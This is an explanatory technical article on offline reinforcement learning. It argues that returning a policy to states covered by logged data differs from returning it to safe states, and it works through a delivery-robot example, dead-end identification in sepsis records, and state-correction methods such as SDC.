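# Why returning to dataset support is not the same as returning to safe states

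## Offline reinforcement learning and what dataset support says about a state

Offline reinforcement learning trains a program to act using only logs of past behavior, with no further trials in the environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the program act, receive a score and adjust, which can be slow, expensive or dangerous in a hospital or on a public road. Offline methods avoid these trials. However, they give the program little information about situations the logs don't cover, so some methods train it to steer back toward logged situations when it strays. Researchers call this state correction. But the logs contain accidents and poor decisions as well as good ones, so the program may return to a situation where things went badly. How much this matters depends on what counts as being "in the data" and what follows from it.

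### A delivery robot and its logs

A small robot carries groceries along city sidewalks and logs one line of data every second. A *state* describes the robot's situation at one moment, here its position, speed, tilt, distance from the curb and battery charge. An *action* is the command sent to the wheels in that state, such as a steering angle and a target speed. The *transition* rule gives the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action, since the same command sometimes ends in a skid. A *reward* is a number for each step. For example, the operating company might count +10 for a completed delivery, −50 for tipping over and zero for everything else. A *policy*, written π, assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a widely cited tutorial, defines a Markov decision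 process as the states, actions, transition rule and rewards, together with a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The learner has to find the policy, which is not part of the Markov decision process.

The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards when that policy acts from there on:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from s.

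Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for reaching the customer's door and loses 50 for tipping over, with γ = 0.99 per second. Ten seconds from the door on dry pavement, under a policy that never fails from there, the state's value is 10 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.0. On ice at the same distance, where the policy tips the robot over immediately one time in five, the value is 0.8 × 9.0 − 0.2 × 50, or about −2.8. A steadier policy would give the same icy state a higher value. Value therefore depends on both the state and the policy, which matters when a log contains drivers of different skill. The related Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and then following π.

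Each line of the log holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The offline learner receives only a fixed set of these lines. The *behavior policy* is whatever chose the logged actions. For the robot, it might be a mixture of remote human drivers in some districts, an old rule-based controller in others, and a few weeks of deliberate experiment. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the logged states also come from the behavior policy, because its decisions led the robot to them. Nobody selected those states for being informative or good.

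The simplest way to use a log is behavior cloning, which the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as training a policy to predict the logged action from the logged state. Cloning assumes that an expert produced the data. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses the rewards to work out which parts of a mediocre record to imitate, with the aim of outperforming whoever produced it. This requires acting differently from them. Levine and colleagues trace the difficulty of the field to this requirement, since the learner must predict what would have happened under courses of action that are missing from the log, using a model fitted to the log.

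### Unfamiliar actions in training, unfamiliar states in deployment

An out-of-distribution (OOD) action is one that the behavior policy would not take in a given logged state. It causes errors during training, before the robot has moved. Most methods learn Q-values by bootstrapping, where the training target for Q(s, a) is r + γQ(s′, a′). The next state s′ comes from the log, but a′ is the action that the *new* policy would choose there. Suppose that in s′ the drivers always braked or coasted, with Q-values of 3 and 4, and that the neural network estimates 9 for accelerating, which no driver ever tried. The target for the preceding step is then about 8.9, while the logged actions would give at most 4.0. The policy learns to pick the action with the highest Q-value, so it learns to accelerate, and the inflated value raises the targets of earlier steps. *SMAC* (2026) describes the same feedback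 between overestimated Q-values and the choice of bad actions.

An online learner would try accelerating, observe the result and lower its estimate, but an offline learner can't correct itself this way. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which the real performance of an offline-trained policy first rose and then fell sharply as training went on. They conclude that this differs from ordinary overfitting, because larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall.

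As Levine and colleagues point out, offline RL training never evaluates the policy or the Q-function at a state outside the log, so a shift in states harms the policy only in deployment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the out-of-distribution (OOD) state problem as the existence of a state s that the learned policy visits in the test environment, d^π(s) > 0, but that has zero density in the dataset, d_D(s) = 0. The paper reserves the term "OOD action" for actions in logged states, which keeps the two problems separate. In an OOD state, the network still outputs a steering command, but nothing in training has tied that command to its consequences.

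Mao and colleagues list several ways a deployed policy can reach out-of-distribution (OOD) states. It may take an unfamiliar action that leads somewhere unfamiliar. The environment may be random, so a robot that only repeats logged commands in logged states can still skid to a spot absent from the logs, or start its day at a loading dock that the logs don't include. An outside force, such as a gust of wind or a passer-by, may also push it there. Only the first of these comes from the policy's choice of action, so a method that suppressed OOD actions perfectly would still leave a robot exposed to OOD states.

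Even the part that depends on actions is hard to control. Levine and colleagues show that if the learned policy differs from the behavior policy by at most ε in Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), the resulting state distributions differ by at most an amount of order ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,000. They call the bound very loose in practice, but it fits the intuition that small differences in steering can add up until a car is on a different street.

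Imitation learning shows most clearly how badly leaving the dataset's support can go, even when the learner has the correct action for every logged state. Suppose the learner makes mistakes at a rate ε on states like the logged ones, over a trip of H steps. At each step there is a chance of order ε that a mistake takes it to unfamiliar states, where it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the trip. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow like H²ε, up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, a 100-step trip with a 1 percent error rate gives 100 mistakes, one at every step. If the learner can instead visit states on its own and receive correct actions there, the bound drops to Hε, or one mistake in this example. The result concerns cloning, not offline reinforcement learning proper, and Levine and colleagues offer it as a warning.

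Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, looked for the effect in policies trained offline on six simulated tasks (mazes, a kitchen, a robotic hand) and then trained further with live interaction. They measured how far the policy's actions were from an expert's on training states, on held-out states from the same log, and on states the policy itself visited. In many of the tasks, only the error on self-visited states fell, while the errors on logged states often stayed completely flat. They interpret this to mean that current methods often do about as well as they can on logged states and lose performance elsewhere. The evidence is limited because a pretrained expert stood in for the optimal policy, and because the self-visited states included some close to the log and some far from it.

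### Support and density

*LASER* (2026) defines the support of a probability distribution p in the textbook way, as the set of points x with p(x) > 0. For a dataset, the *support over states* is the set of states that the data-collecting process visits with non-zero probability. The stricter *support over state-action pairs* is the set of pairs that it produces with non-zero probability. If a robot has reached a certain curb a thousand times and always stopped there, the state is in support, but the pair "at this curb, drive on" is not. *Data density* is how often the dataset visits a state or its surroundings. Two street corners can both be in support while one has a thousand times the density of the other.

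If the sidewalk were a grid of 400 squares, we could determine support by counting visits to each square. Real states are lists of continuous measurements, and for them the definition can be too narrow or too broad. A robot practically never stands twice at exactly the same distance from the curb with exactly the same tilt, so if OOD means "absent from the dataset", practically every state in deployment is OOD. If support instead refers to the process that generated the dataset, a little Gaussian noise in the steering gives every steering angle a positive density, so every action is in support, including actions that would almost never appear in the logs.

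Some researchers define support with a probability threshold. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts an action as supported if the behavior policy's probability for it exceeds a threshold ε, which "determines the support". *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form of definition and adds that a state missing from the dataset has no supported actions. Others use distance. For navigation tasks, *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) assumes that every reachable state has a logged state within some small radius.

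Whether a state counts as in support can depend on the radius the analyst chooses. Suppose a robot is 31.0 centimeters from the curb and the nearest logged distances are 30.2 and 32.1. The robot is in support with a radius of one centimeter but not with a radius of half a centimeter. With several measurements, the analyst also has to decide how many degrees of tilt count as much as one centimeter of distance, which can't be determined from the logs. The data also become sparse quickly as measurements are added. If each measurement needs ten grid steps, two measurements make 100 cells and ten make ten billion, more than any fleet will fill. The navigation paper therefore proposes a grid to guarantee coverage only for two or three dimensions.

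Another way to define support is to include whatever lies between logged actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) separates unlogged actions into those inside the convex hull of the logged ones (roughly, any blend of them) and those outside. Outside the hull, no data constrain the Q-function, and its errors can grow without control. In the paper's test, the logged actions averaged 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible size, while a policy that simply maximized the learned Q-value almost always chose actions at the edge of the permitted range. Q-value estimates are therefore more trustworthy inside the hull than outside it, but an action inside the hull can still be unsafe. If the logged drivers avoided a lamppost by steering 20 degrees to the left or 20 degrees to the right, the hull also includes driving straight into it.

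Density estimation requires similar choices. A common technique places a small bump on every logged point, adds up the bumps and compares the total with a cut-off, and the user chooses both the width of the bumps and the cut-off. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps a policy in high-density regions, so its performance guarantee depends on the error of the density estimate. Whether a state counts as in support always depends on the chosen distance or threshold and on the units.

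### What support gives, and what it leaves out

Staying near the data makes a learner's predictions more accurate. A network trained on thousands of examples from a busy crossing is likely to predict the next second at that crossing well, because the ordinary guarantees of supervised learning apply to new cases from the same source, though not to cases from elsewhere. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), a medical study of devices that assist the circulation, uses the density of training data to judge whether its learned model of the patient is reliable, and penalizes states whose estimated density falls below a cut-off. It prefers density to a measure of the model's uncertainty because some states are noisy by nature even when the data cover them well, and a method that mistakes that noise for a lack of data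 steers the policy away from them.

This is only a tendency. A state can have many neighbors in the log that all come from one faulty sensor. The logged data also have to be relevant to the policy under consideration. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends computing an effective sample size, which weights the data by that relevance. If 10,000 samples have an effective sample size of 500, they give about as much information about the policy as 500 samples drawn from it.

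Dataset support does not measure whether a state is good. The probability of a logged trip is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the behavior policy's probability for the action and the transition probability for the next state. Support and density over states come from that product, which does not include the reward. If every reward in the robot's log were flipped in sign, so that tipping over earned +50, every state would keep the same density and a test for support would give the same results, but the value of every state under any fixed policy would change sign.

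Mao and colleagues mapped 50,000 states from a standard dataset of a simulated running robot. They colored each state by the value a well-trained policy could achieve from it, as estimated by a value function they had trained with live interaction. The logged region contains an area of low value, though low value here means poor running, not danger. Two common offline methods also wandered into states outside the log, and those states had extremely low values, so in this case staying near the data was much better than leaving it. This explains why support became such a popular target.

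Unfamiliar does not mean bad, either. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) used its own criterion to sort the unfamiliar actions encountered during training into beneficial and detrimental ones. The beneficial actions clearly outnumbered the detrimental ones on two kinds of dataset from middling policies, and the numbers were about equal where the dataset already included expert behavior. This evidence concerns actions, not states, but it supports the view of Ni and colleagues that absence from a dataset reflects missing knowledge, not poor quality.

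### How bad states get into logs

Offline datasets contain unsafe states partly because engineers add exploration on purpose. Data from a single expert cover few states, and a policy that leaves those states has no data to guide it. Park and colleagues tested the trade-off between coverage and action quality with datasets from experts whose actions carried different amounts of added noise. Performance generally improved as the data covered more states, even though the logged actions got worse. They advise practitioners to put coverage ahead of quality when collecting data, especially around the states that a good policy is likely to visit. The advice is reasonable for learning values, but it also fills the log with states that a good driver would never enter, all of which then count as familiar.

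Weak operators can add poor behavior to a dataset unintentionally. The common D4RL benchmark imitates this with logs of the same simulated robots run by random actions, half-trained controllers, or a mix of half-trained controllers and experts. In the results that Mao and colleagues report for three walking and running robots, behavior cloning scored between 1.2 and 4.1 on the random logs and between 51.7 and 101.2 on the logs that included experts, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Cloning pulls the policy toward the logged behavior in each case, so the result depends on how good that behavior was.

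Datasets can also contain failed trials. If the robot misjudges a ramp and tips over, the approach, the tilt and the fall all stay in the log unless someone deletes the trip. Near-misses are harder to recognize. Suppose one wheel drops off the curb, and an experienced remote driver takes over, turns hard and saves the delivery. The log now shows a tilted robot at the edge of traffic, followed by a reward of +10. That sequence is good evidence of what this driver could do from the tilted state, but weak evidence of what a newly trained policy would do. The state is still in support, and the logged reward even makes it look promising.

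Density reflects the collector's habits, weighted by the number of time steps spent in each state. A robot that gets stuck against a fence for 40 minutes contributes 2,400 nearly identical lines, while a clean 20-second crossing contributes 20 and a fall ends the recording. By density alone, the fence is the most familiar place in the neighborhood. Habits also vary from state to state. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) calls such data heteroskedastic. In some states everyone who collected the data did the same thing, and in others their actions varied widely, so staying close to the behavior policy is more useful in some states than in others.

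Coverage and density can rank the same datasets in opposite orders. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which studies scheduling jobs across factory machines, compared logs of random decisions with logs that combined fixed dispatching rules and a genetic algorithm. The random logs contained about twice as many distinct state-action pairs, but the combined logs were the densest around the decisions of a high-quality reference schedule. Which logs give better support therefore depends on whether support means coverage of the whole space or density in the useful part of it.

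Gaps in a log are just as hard to interpret. The robot company's log may have no entries from the railway embankment because every driver knew to keep off it, and none from the new footbridge because it opened last week.

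## What makes a state safe

The robot company needs a definition of safety that doesn't depend on its log before it can call the railway embankment dangerous and the footbridge harmless. Several definitions are in use, and the same state can be safe under one and unsafe under another. The weakest requires only that no accident has happened yet. A stronger one requires that some way of driving would avoid an accident from that state on. The strictest requires that the robot's current policy will avoid one. Many offline methods use none of these definitions and instead rank states by value.

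### From no failure yet to safe under the running policy

Every definition of safety starts from a *failure set*, the states that count as failures in themselves. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, call these error states, and control ends when the system enters one. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) specifies that an error state involves damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require a function h(x) of the state x to stay at or below zero at every step. For the delivery robot, h could be the tilt minus 40 degrees, a limit that someone has to choose.

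Suppose the robot is driving straight toward the edge of a loading dock at 3 meters per second, between two walls that leave no room to turn. Braking reduces its speed by 3 meters per second every second, so it needs 1.5 meters to stop. One meter from the edge, it is upright and undamaged, but h is below zero. It will go over the edge less than half a second later, whatever command it receives.

A planner that checks only a short way ahead may miss the problem. If it looks 0.3 seconds ahead, it would accept the robot's position at one meter, because the robot covers only 77 centimeters in that time under full braking. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore calls a policy "endlessly feasible" in a state only if it meets the planner's constraints there and in every state that follows.

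Yang and colleagues call a state feasible if at least one policy starting from that state keeps h(x) at or below zero forever. Such a state is *recoverable*. When the robot is moving at full speed at the dock, the recoverable positions are those at least 1.5 meters from the edge.

A recoverable state is dangerous if the policy in charge won't recover from it. Suppose a robot is driving toward an edge at its full speed of 3 meters per second, and it needs 1.5 meters to stop once the brakes act. An expert remote driver who starts braking after 0.1 seconds needs 1.8 meters in total, and a newly trained policy that starts braking after 0.5 seconds needs 3 meters. Suppose also that the log contains 40 approaches in which the expert was two meters from the edge at full speed, and all 40 ended with a stop and a completed delivery. The state is familiar, no logged failure follows it, and its rewards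 are good, but the new policy would go over the edge from there every time.

Forty successes are not strong evidence that even the expert is reliable in that position, because a driver who fails there 7 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 40 times in a row.

Yang and colleagues separate the two notions by defining a feasible region for each policy, the set of states from which that policy never violates the constraint. They call this region the policy's safe working area. It always lies inside the set of recoverable states, and how much of that set it fills depends on how good the policy is.

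Their definitions assume that each action has one definite result. When results are random, safety becomes a matter of probability. Geibel and Wysotzki define the *risk* of a state x under a policy π as

ρ^π(x) = P(the system enters the failure set at some step | it starts in x and follows π).

If the dock is dry, the risk two meters from the edge is 0 under the expert and 1 under the new policy. If there may be ice on the dock, both risks can be between 0 and 1. In the strict sense, a state is *recoverable* if the best possible policy has a risk of 0 from it, and a *dead-end* if that risk is 1. Randomness also creates states that are neither. For example, a robot that has to cross ice to get home might fall 20 percent of the time even under the best possible policy.

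Researchers disagree about which policy should be used to judge whether a state is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) argues that existing methods are too conservative because they judge states by the policy that performs the task. At the dock, this would rule out every position within 3 meters of the edge, although a better driver could work there safely. The paper also argues that a learner can't correct this bias without violating safety, presumably because it would have to enter the forbidden states to learn that it can escape them. Its method instead judges each state by a separate policy that minimizes harm and ignores the task reward. This makes sense if the separate policy can take over in an emergency. If the robot has only the task policy, states that a better driver could escape may still be dangerous for it.

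### Dead-ends and rescue states

Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced dead-ends to help programs that learn by trial and error, which can waste many steps on attempts that are already lost. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, adapted the idea to fixed hospital records. They call the last observation in each record a terminal state. It is positive if the patient recovers and leaves intensive care, and negative if the patient dies. Their two definitions are:

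- A state s is a *dead-end* if P(negative outcome | s, π) = 1 for every policy π.
- A state s is a *rescue state* if P(positive outcome | s, π) = 1 for at least one policy π.

A patient in a dead-end stays in dead-ends until death. A patient in a rescue state can leave it after a single wrong treatment, because the definition requires only that a right treatment exists at each step, not that the patient receives it. Many patients are in neither kind of state. A rescue state must also allow a good ending, while a recoverable state only has to allow the patient to avoid a bad one. For example, a robot that can only stay safely parked is in a recoverable state but not a rescue state, because it will never make its delivery.

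Hospital records show when patients died or were discharged, but not when death became unavoidable. On a poster about the study, Fatemi and colleagues point out that terminal states come with a signal, while dead-ends and rescue states don't, and that both can occur long before the end. Dead-ends have no signal because a state is a dead-end only if every possible future from it ends in death, and a record contains only one of those futures. The doctor also has the same treatments to choose from after the patient enters a dead-end, so the record doesn't show that none of them will work anymore.

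Fatemi and colleagues illustrate this with LifeGate, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a "life gate" and avoid "death gates." In one zone, whatever the agent does, it moves one square toward a death gate with probability 0.7 and stays put with probability 0.3. Crossing a zone seven squares wide would take ten steps on average, and none of the agent's actions along the way would have any effect. The agent observes only its position, so the zone looks like any other part of the grid. The squares next to the zone are probably the most important to flag, because they may be the last place where an action can help.

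Since no one labels dead-ends, Fatemi and colleagues estimate them from outcomes. They make two copies of the original Markov decision process and change only the rewards. The D-process, for bad outcomes, has a reward of −1 for a transition into death, and the R-process, for good outcomes, has a reward of +1 for a transition into recovery. All other rewards are 0, and neither process discounts later rewards (γ = 1).

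The total reward of a patient's trajectory in the D-process is therefore −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the expected total is the probability of death with a minus sign. Let Q*_D(s, a) be the value of giving treatment a in state s and the best possible treatments afterwards. Then −Q*_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of death that anyone can achieve after giving a. Fatemi and colleagues prove that it has three parts:

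−Q*_D = P_D + F_D + M_D (each term for the same s and a)

Here P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end, F_D is the probability of immediate death, and M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both for now but dies later despite the best possible care. Suppose a treatment kills 10 percent of patients immediately and puts 30 percent into a dead-end. One in four of the other 60 percent will die later even with the best care, which is 15 percent of all patients. The lowest achievable probability of death is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.55, so Q*_D is −0.55. The maximum hope of a positive outcome is 1 + Q*_D, or 0.45 here.

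A state is a dead-end exactly when Q*_D is −1 for every treatment. A state is a rescue state exactly when Q*_R, the corresponding value in the R-process, is 1 for at least one treatment. Both results hold only without discounting. With γ = 0.9, certain death ten steps later would have a value of about −0.35, the same as a 35 percent chance of immediate death.

The next step is to restrict the policy. Fatemi and colleagues' *security condition* requires that for any λ between 0 and 1,

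if P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ.

If a treatment leads to a dead-end or to immediate death at least 80 percent of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20 percent of the time. No one knows P_D and F_D directly. However, any policy that keeps π(s, a) at or below 1 + Q*_D(s, a) satisfies the condition for every λ, because Q*_D includes both probabilities as well as M_D. In the example, the condition permits the treatment up to 60 percent of the time, and the bound based on Q*_D permits it up to 45 percent.

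This condition provides only modest safety because it limits each treatment separately. It permits a treatment that kills or dooms 40 percent of patients even if a harmless alternative is available. No policy can satisfy it inside a dead-end, because every treatment's probability is limited to 0 and the probabilities must add up to 1. It is useful just before a dead-end, when there is still a choice to make.

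Learning to avoid dead-ends is much easier than learning to find the best treatment. Every state that follows a dead-end is either another dead-end or death, so the learner can recognize one without knowing the consequences of all the other treatments. Fatemi and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, only the values of treatments that certainly lead to dead-ends have to be exact. One of those assumptions holds if the learner starts with a value of −1 for everything, but they warn that treatments missing from the data then keep that value. The learner therefore treats them as leading to dead-ends, whether or not they do.

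### Dead-ends in the records of sepsis patients

Sepsis is a medical emergency in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports that the risk of dying in hospital is roughly 10 to 30 percent, and above 40 percent for patients with septic shock. Treatment can also contribute to a patient's decline, so Fatemi and colleagues chose sepsis to test a method for finding treatments to avoid.

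They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, and selected 19,611 patients with presumed sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They divided each stay into four-hour steps with 44 measurements per step. The 25 possible treatments combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network summarized each patient's history as a state, and two more estimated the values in the D-process and the R-process. They trained on 75 percent of the patients and reported results on a held-out 20 percent, which included 282 patients who died.

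The flag for a state uses the median of the estimated values of the 25 treatments, because the highest estimate is the one most likely to be a large error. A red flag requires a median of −0.25 or lower from the D-network and 0.75 or lower from the R-network. These thresholds were chosen to keep both false alarms and missed cases low. A dead-end has a theoretical value of −1 on the D-network, so a red flag marks a patient whose estimated risk of death is substantially raised, but it doesn't show that death is unavoidable. The paper also warns against reading the flags as exact dead-ends.

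Red flags were rare among survivors and became more common among the other patients as death approached. Twenty-four hours before the end of the record, the state carried a red flag for 10.6 percent of the patients who died and 0.1 percent of those who survived. Four hours before the end, the figures were 22.0 percent and 0.3 percent, or about 60 patients who died and 8 who survived. A red flag at that point was therefore a strong sign of death, but nearly four out of five of the patients who died had no red flag on their state. Flags on individual treatments followed a similar pattern. Twenty-four hours before the end, 12.2 percent of the treatments given to patients who died were flagged, against 0.6 percent for survivors.

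The flags also tended to persist. About a third of the patients who died kept a red flag for more than eight hours at some point, compared with 0.5 percent of survivors. Of the patients who died, 89.3 percent had no flag during their first eight hours. This suggests that many of them entered the dangerous region during their stay, as the idea of a dead-end predicts.

To find when things went wrong, Fatemi and colleagues then compared 77 survivors with 74 patients who died, all with at least 24 hours of data before their first flag and 16 hours after it. The two groups had similar estimated values and similar scores on a standard measure of organ failure before the flag, and diverged afterwards. The estimated values started to drop four to eight hours before the flag, as doses of fluid and vasopressors rose sharply. The treatments doctors gave also had clearly lower estimated values than the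 best five of the 25. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that better treatments were available, and that the choice of treatment may help push patients into dead-ends.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the flags predict death. Doctors can see things that aren't among the 44 measurements, and they may have raised the doses because they saw the patient getting worse, in which case the decline caused the treatment. The paper leaves this causal question to future work, and it does not test the method on another hospital's data or include a clinician review of the treatments the method flagged.

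"Death" in the data means the last recorded point before an expected death, which includes cases where the hospital disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors usually withdraw care from patients in a certain condition, nearly all records from that condition will end in death, and a method trained on them will tend to find a dead-end there even if further treatment could have saved some of those patients. "Every possible treatment" also means only the 25 combinations in the dataset, not everything medicine could offer. Still, the flagged patients came from the same hospital records as the training data, so being in a familiar kind of state did not protect them.

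### The risk-sensitive version

The D-network estimates an average over possible futures. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) argues that this makes the original method too optimistic, because an average can overlook rare but critical outcomes. Its method, DistDeD, estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each treatment and uses the average of the worst part, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 0.1, CVaR is the average over the worst 10 percent of outcomes. It is never higher than the ordinary average, so the security condition still holds.

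Killian and colleagues tested DistDeD on MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital, using hourly data from 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died. DistDeD raised warnings 10 hours earlier than the original method on average. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the original method, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the patients who died from those who survived.

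DistDeD's earlier warnings are less impressive than they sound, because its false alarms for patients who survived also came earlier, by about as much. This follows partly from how the CVaR is calculated. In the D-process, every outcome is either −1 or 0. If a treatment leads to death 5 percent of the time, half of the worst tenth of outcomes are deaths, and the CVaR is −0.5. If it leads to death 10 percent of the time or more, the CVaR is −1. With perfect estimates, the CVaR would therefore be −10 times the probability of death, with a minimum of −1. It would reach any given threshold sooner than the ordinary average does, but it couldn't rank patients better.

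The improvement in ranking must therefore come from better estimates, and a comparison in the paper supports this. Adding a penalty that lowers the estimated values of treatments missing from the data raised the original method's score from 0.66 to 0.77, without considering the worst outcomes. Estimating the full distribution without the penalty also gave 0.77, and both together gave 0.79. In the D-process a lower value means a higher probability of death, so the penalty makes unfamiliar treatments look more dangerous. It helped here, but it again uses familiarity as a substitute for safety.

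### Value and the probability of failure

The D-process needs its own rewards because ordinary value doesn't measure the probability of failure. Suppose that from state C, the policy gets a return of 100 with probability 0.95, and fails and gets 0 with probability 0.05. From state D, it always gets 90. The values are

V(C) = 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95 and V(D) = 90.

C has the higher value, but a thousand visits to it would lead to about 50 failures, compared with none for D. Some state-correction methods would choose C because they favor logged states with high estimated value. You also can't tell from the value of 95 that C is dangerous, since a state that always gives 95 has the same value.

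One could reply that the problem is the reward, not the value, because the reward should penalize failures. With a penalty of x for each failure, the value of C becomes 95 − 0.05x, which is less than 90 when x is above 100. Ranking by value is then correct for someone who cares only about the average result and has set the right penalty.

Geibel and Wysotzki have two objections to handling failures with a large penalty. The penalty will generally make the policy avoid failures, but it doesn't show how likely a failure is. They also think some harms shouldn't be combined with profits in a single sum. In their example, the return from controlling a chemical plant is the plant's yield, and it seems inappropriate to include in it a penalty for an explosion that affects human lives.

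They keep two numbers instead, the ordinary value and the risk, which they show is an undiscounted value function for a signal that is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise. They then look for the policy with the highest value whose risk stays below a limit ω. The policy has to choose D if the limit is 1 percent, but it can choose C if the limit is 10 percent. Someone still has to pick ω, but it is easier to discuss an acceptable probability of failure than the right number of penalty points. Yang and colleagues allow no violations. They first look for policies that are safe from every recoverable state, then choose among them by value.

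The danger in state C lowers its value by five points, but a harm missing from the reward doesn't lower the value at all. If the robot company's reward counts only deliveries and falls, a route through a crowded playground where the robot hits children's ankles has the same value as an empty street, as long as the robot arrives on time and upright. More data won't fix this, because every logged reward leaves out the same harm. Separate failure labels can help, and some safety filters learn directly from them.

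Discounting can hide a harm that the reward does include. With γ = 0.99 per second, a fall that costs 50 points five minutes from now lowers the current value by only 50 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 2.5. Suppose the robot will complete a delivery in ten seconds, which is worth 9.0 now, and will then certainly tip over five minutes from now. The state's value is about 6.6, which is positive even though the robot is certain to fall. The value is still positive if the state is a dead-end, where no action can prevent the fall.

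The same problem can affect functions meant to measure safety. Yang and colleagues represent the safe region with several functions, including γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. This function is exactly 0 only if a violation never happens, so in theory it is a correct test. But with γ = 0.99, its value for a violation 300 steps away is about 0.05, and a neural network with an error that large can't distinguish it from 0.

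A rare disaster may also have little effect on a state's average return. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 50 points lowers the value by 0.005, far less than the usual errors in a learned value function. If the robot visits the state 2,000 times, there is about an 82 percent chance that the disaster never happens and so never appears in the log. The value estimated from those visits will then be that of a perfectly safe state.

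Measuring the variance of returns doesn't solve this either. Geibel and Wysotzki found that in a simple grid world, the returns of a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible varied no more than those of a policy that headed for the goal as fast as possible.

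## How state correction chooses where to return

Judging whether a state is safe requires a failure set, a policy and an estimate of what that policy will do next. State correction usually skips this judgment, and its training objective determines which part of the logged data the policy returns to. Three state correction methods share most of their design: State Deviation Correction (SDC), Out-of-sample State Recovery (OSR) and Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP).

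### The noise-and-return recipe

An offline learner has few or no examples of a robot returning from an unfamiliar state, so state-correction methods create unfamiliar states by adding small errors to logged ones. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out a procedure that later methods adapted. For one line of the delivery robot's log, it works like this:

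1. Take a logged state s. The robot is 60 centimeters from the curb and driving parallel to it.
2. Add random noise to get a *perturbed state*, ŝ = s + βε, where ε is a draw from a standard normal distribution and β is a small constant. The perturbed robot might be 52 centimeters from the curb.
3. Feed ŝ to the policy, which outputs an action â.
4. Feed ŝ and â to a learned model of the environment, which predicts the next state ŝ′.
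5. Compare ŝ′ with a target taken from the log, and adjust the policy so that the prediction lands closer to the target next time.

Zhang and colleagues hold the learned model fixed in step 5, so training can lower the penalty only by changing the policy's actions.

Even simulated robots often meet unfamiliar states. In one standard task, each of the starting state's 17 measurements is drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual dataset for this task has up to a million steps but only 1,000 starting states. Splitting each range in half gives 2¹⁷, or 131,072, combinations, so 1,000 starts can cover less than 1 percent of them.

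In a simulated navigation task, Zhang and colleagues found that the method failed when the noise level β was too small, because the policy got no practice in unfamiliar states. Performance also fell when β was too large, because the logged target was then too far from the predicted state to be a useful guide.

Noise is a crude substitute for a physical disturbance such as a gust of wind. The recipe doesn't check whether a perturbed state is outside the data. If the noise puts the robot 52 centimeters from the curb, where it has often driven, it has only moved the robot from one logged state to another. The noise also changes each measurement independently, so it can produce a state in which the robot's map position is on the sidewalk but its distance from the curb puts it in the road.

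The method looks only one step ahead. Zhang and colleagues chose this because the learned model is accurate over a single step and because they want the policy to correct a deviation at once, before it grows. If the robot can't return fully in one step, the policy can still lower the penalty by moving closer.

### SDC: where the logged robot went next

SDC learns a dynamics model M, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, and a state transition model U, which predicts the next state from the current state alone. Because U learns from pairs of consecutive logged states, it predicts states the behavior policy tended to move to. When noise perturbs the robot's state s, the target is a sample from U at the original s.

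To measure the distance from the target, SDC uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares two groups of samples:

MMD² = (average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

Zhang and colleagues take four samples from each model and measure the similarity of two states with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) function of the distance between them. Similarity is 1 for identical states and falls toward 0 as the distance grows.

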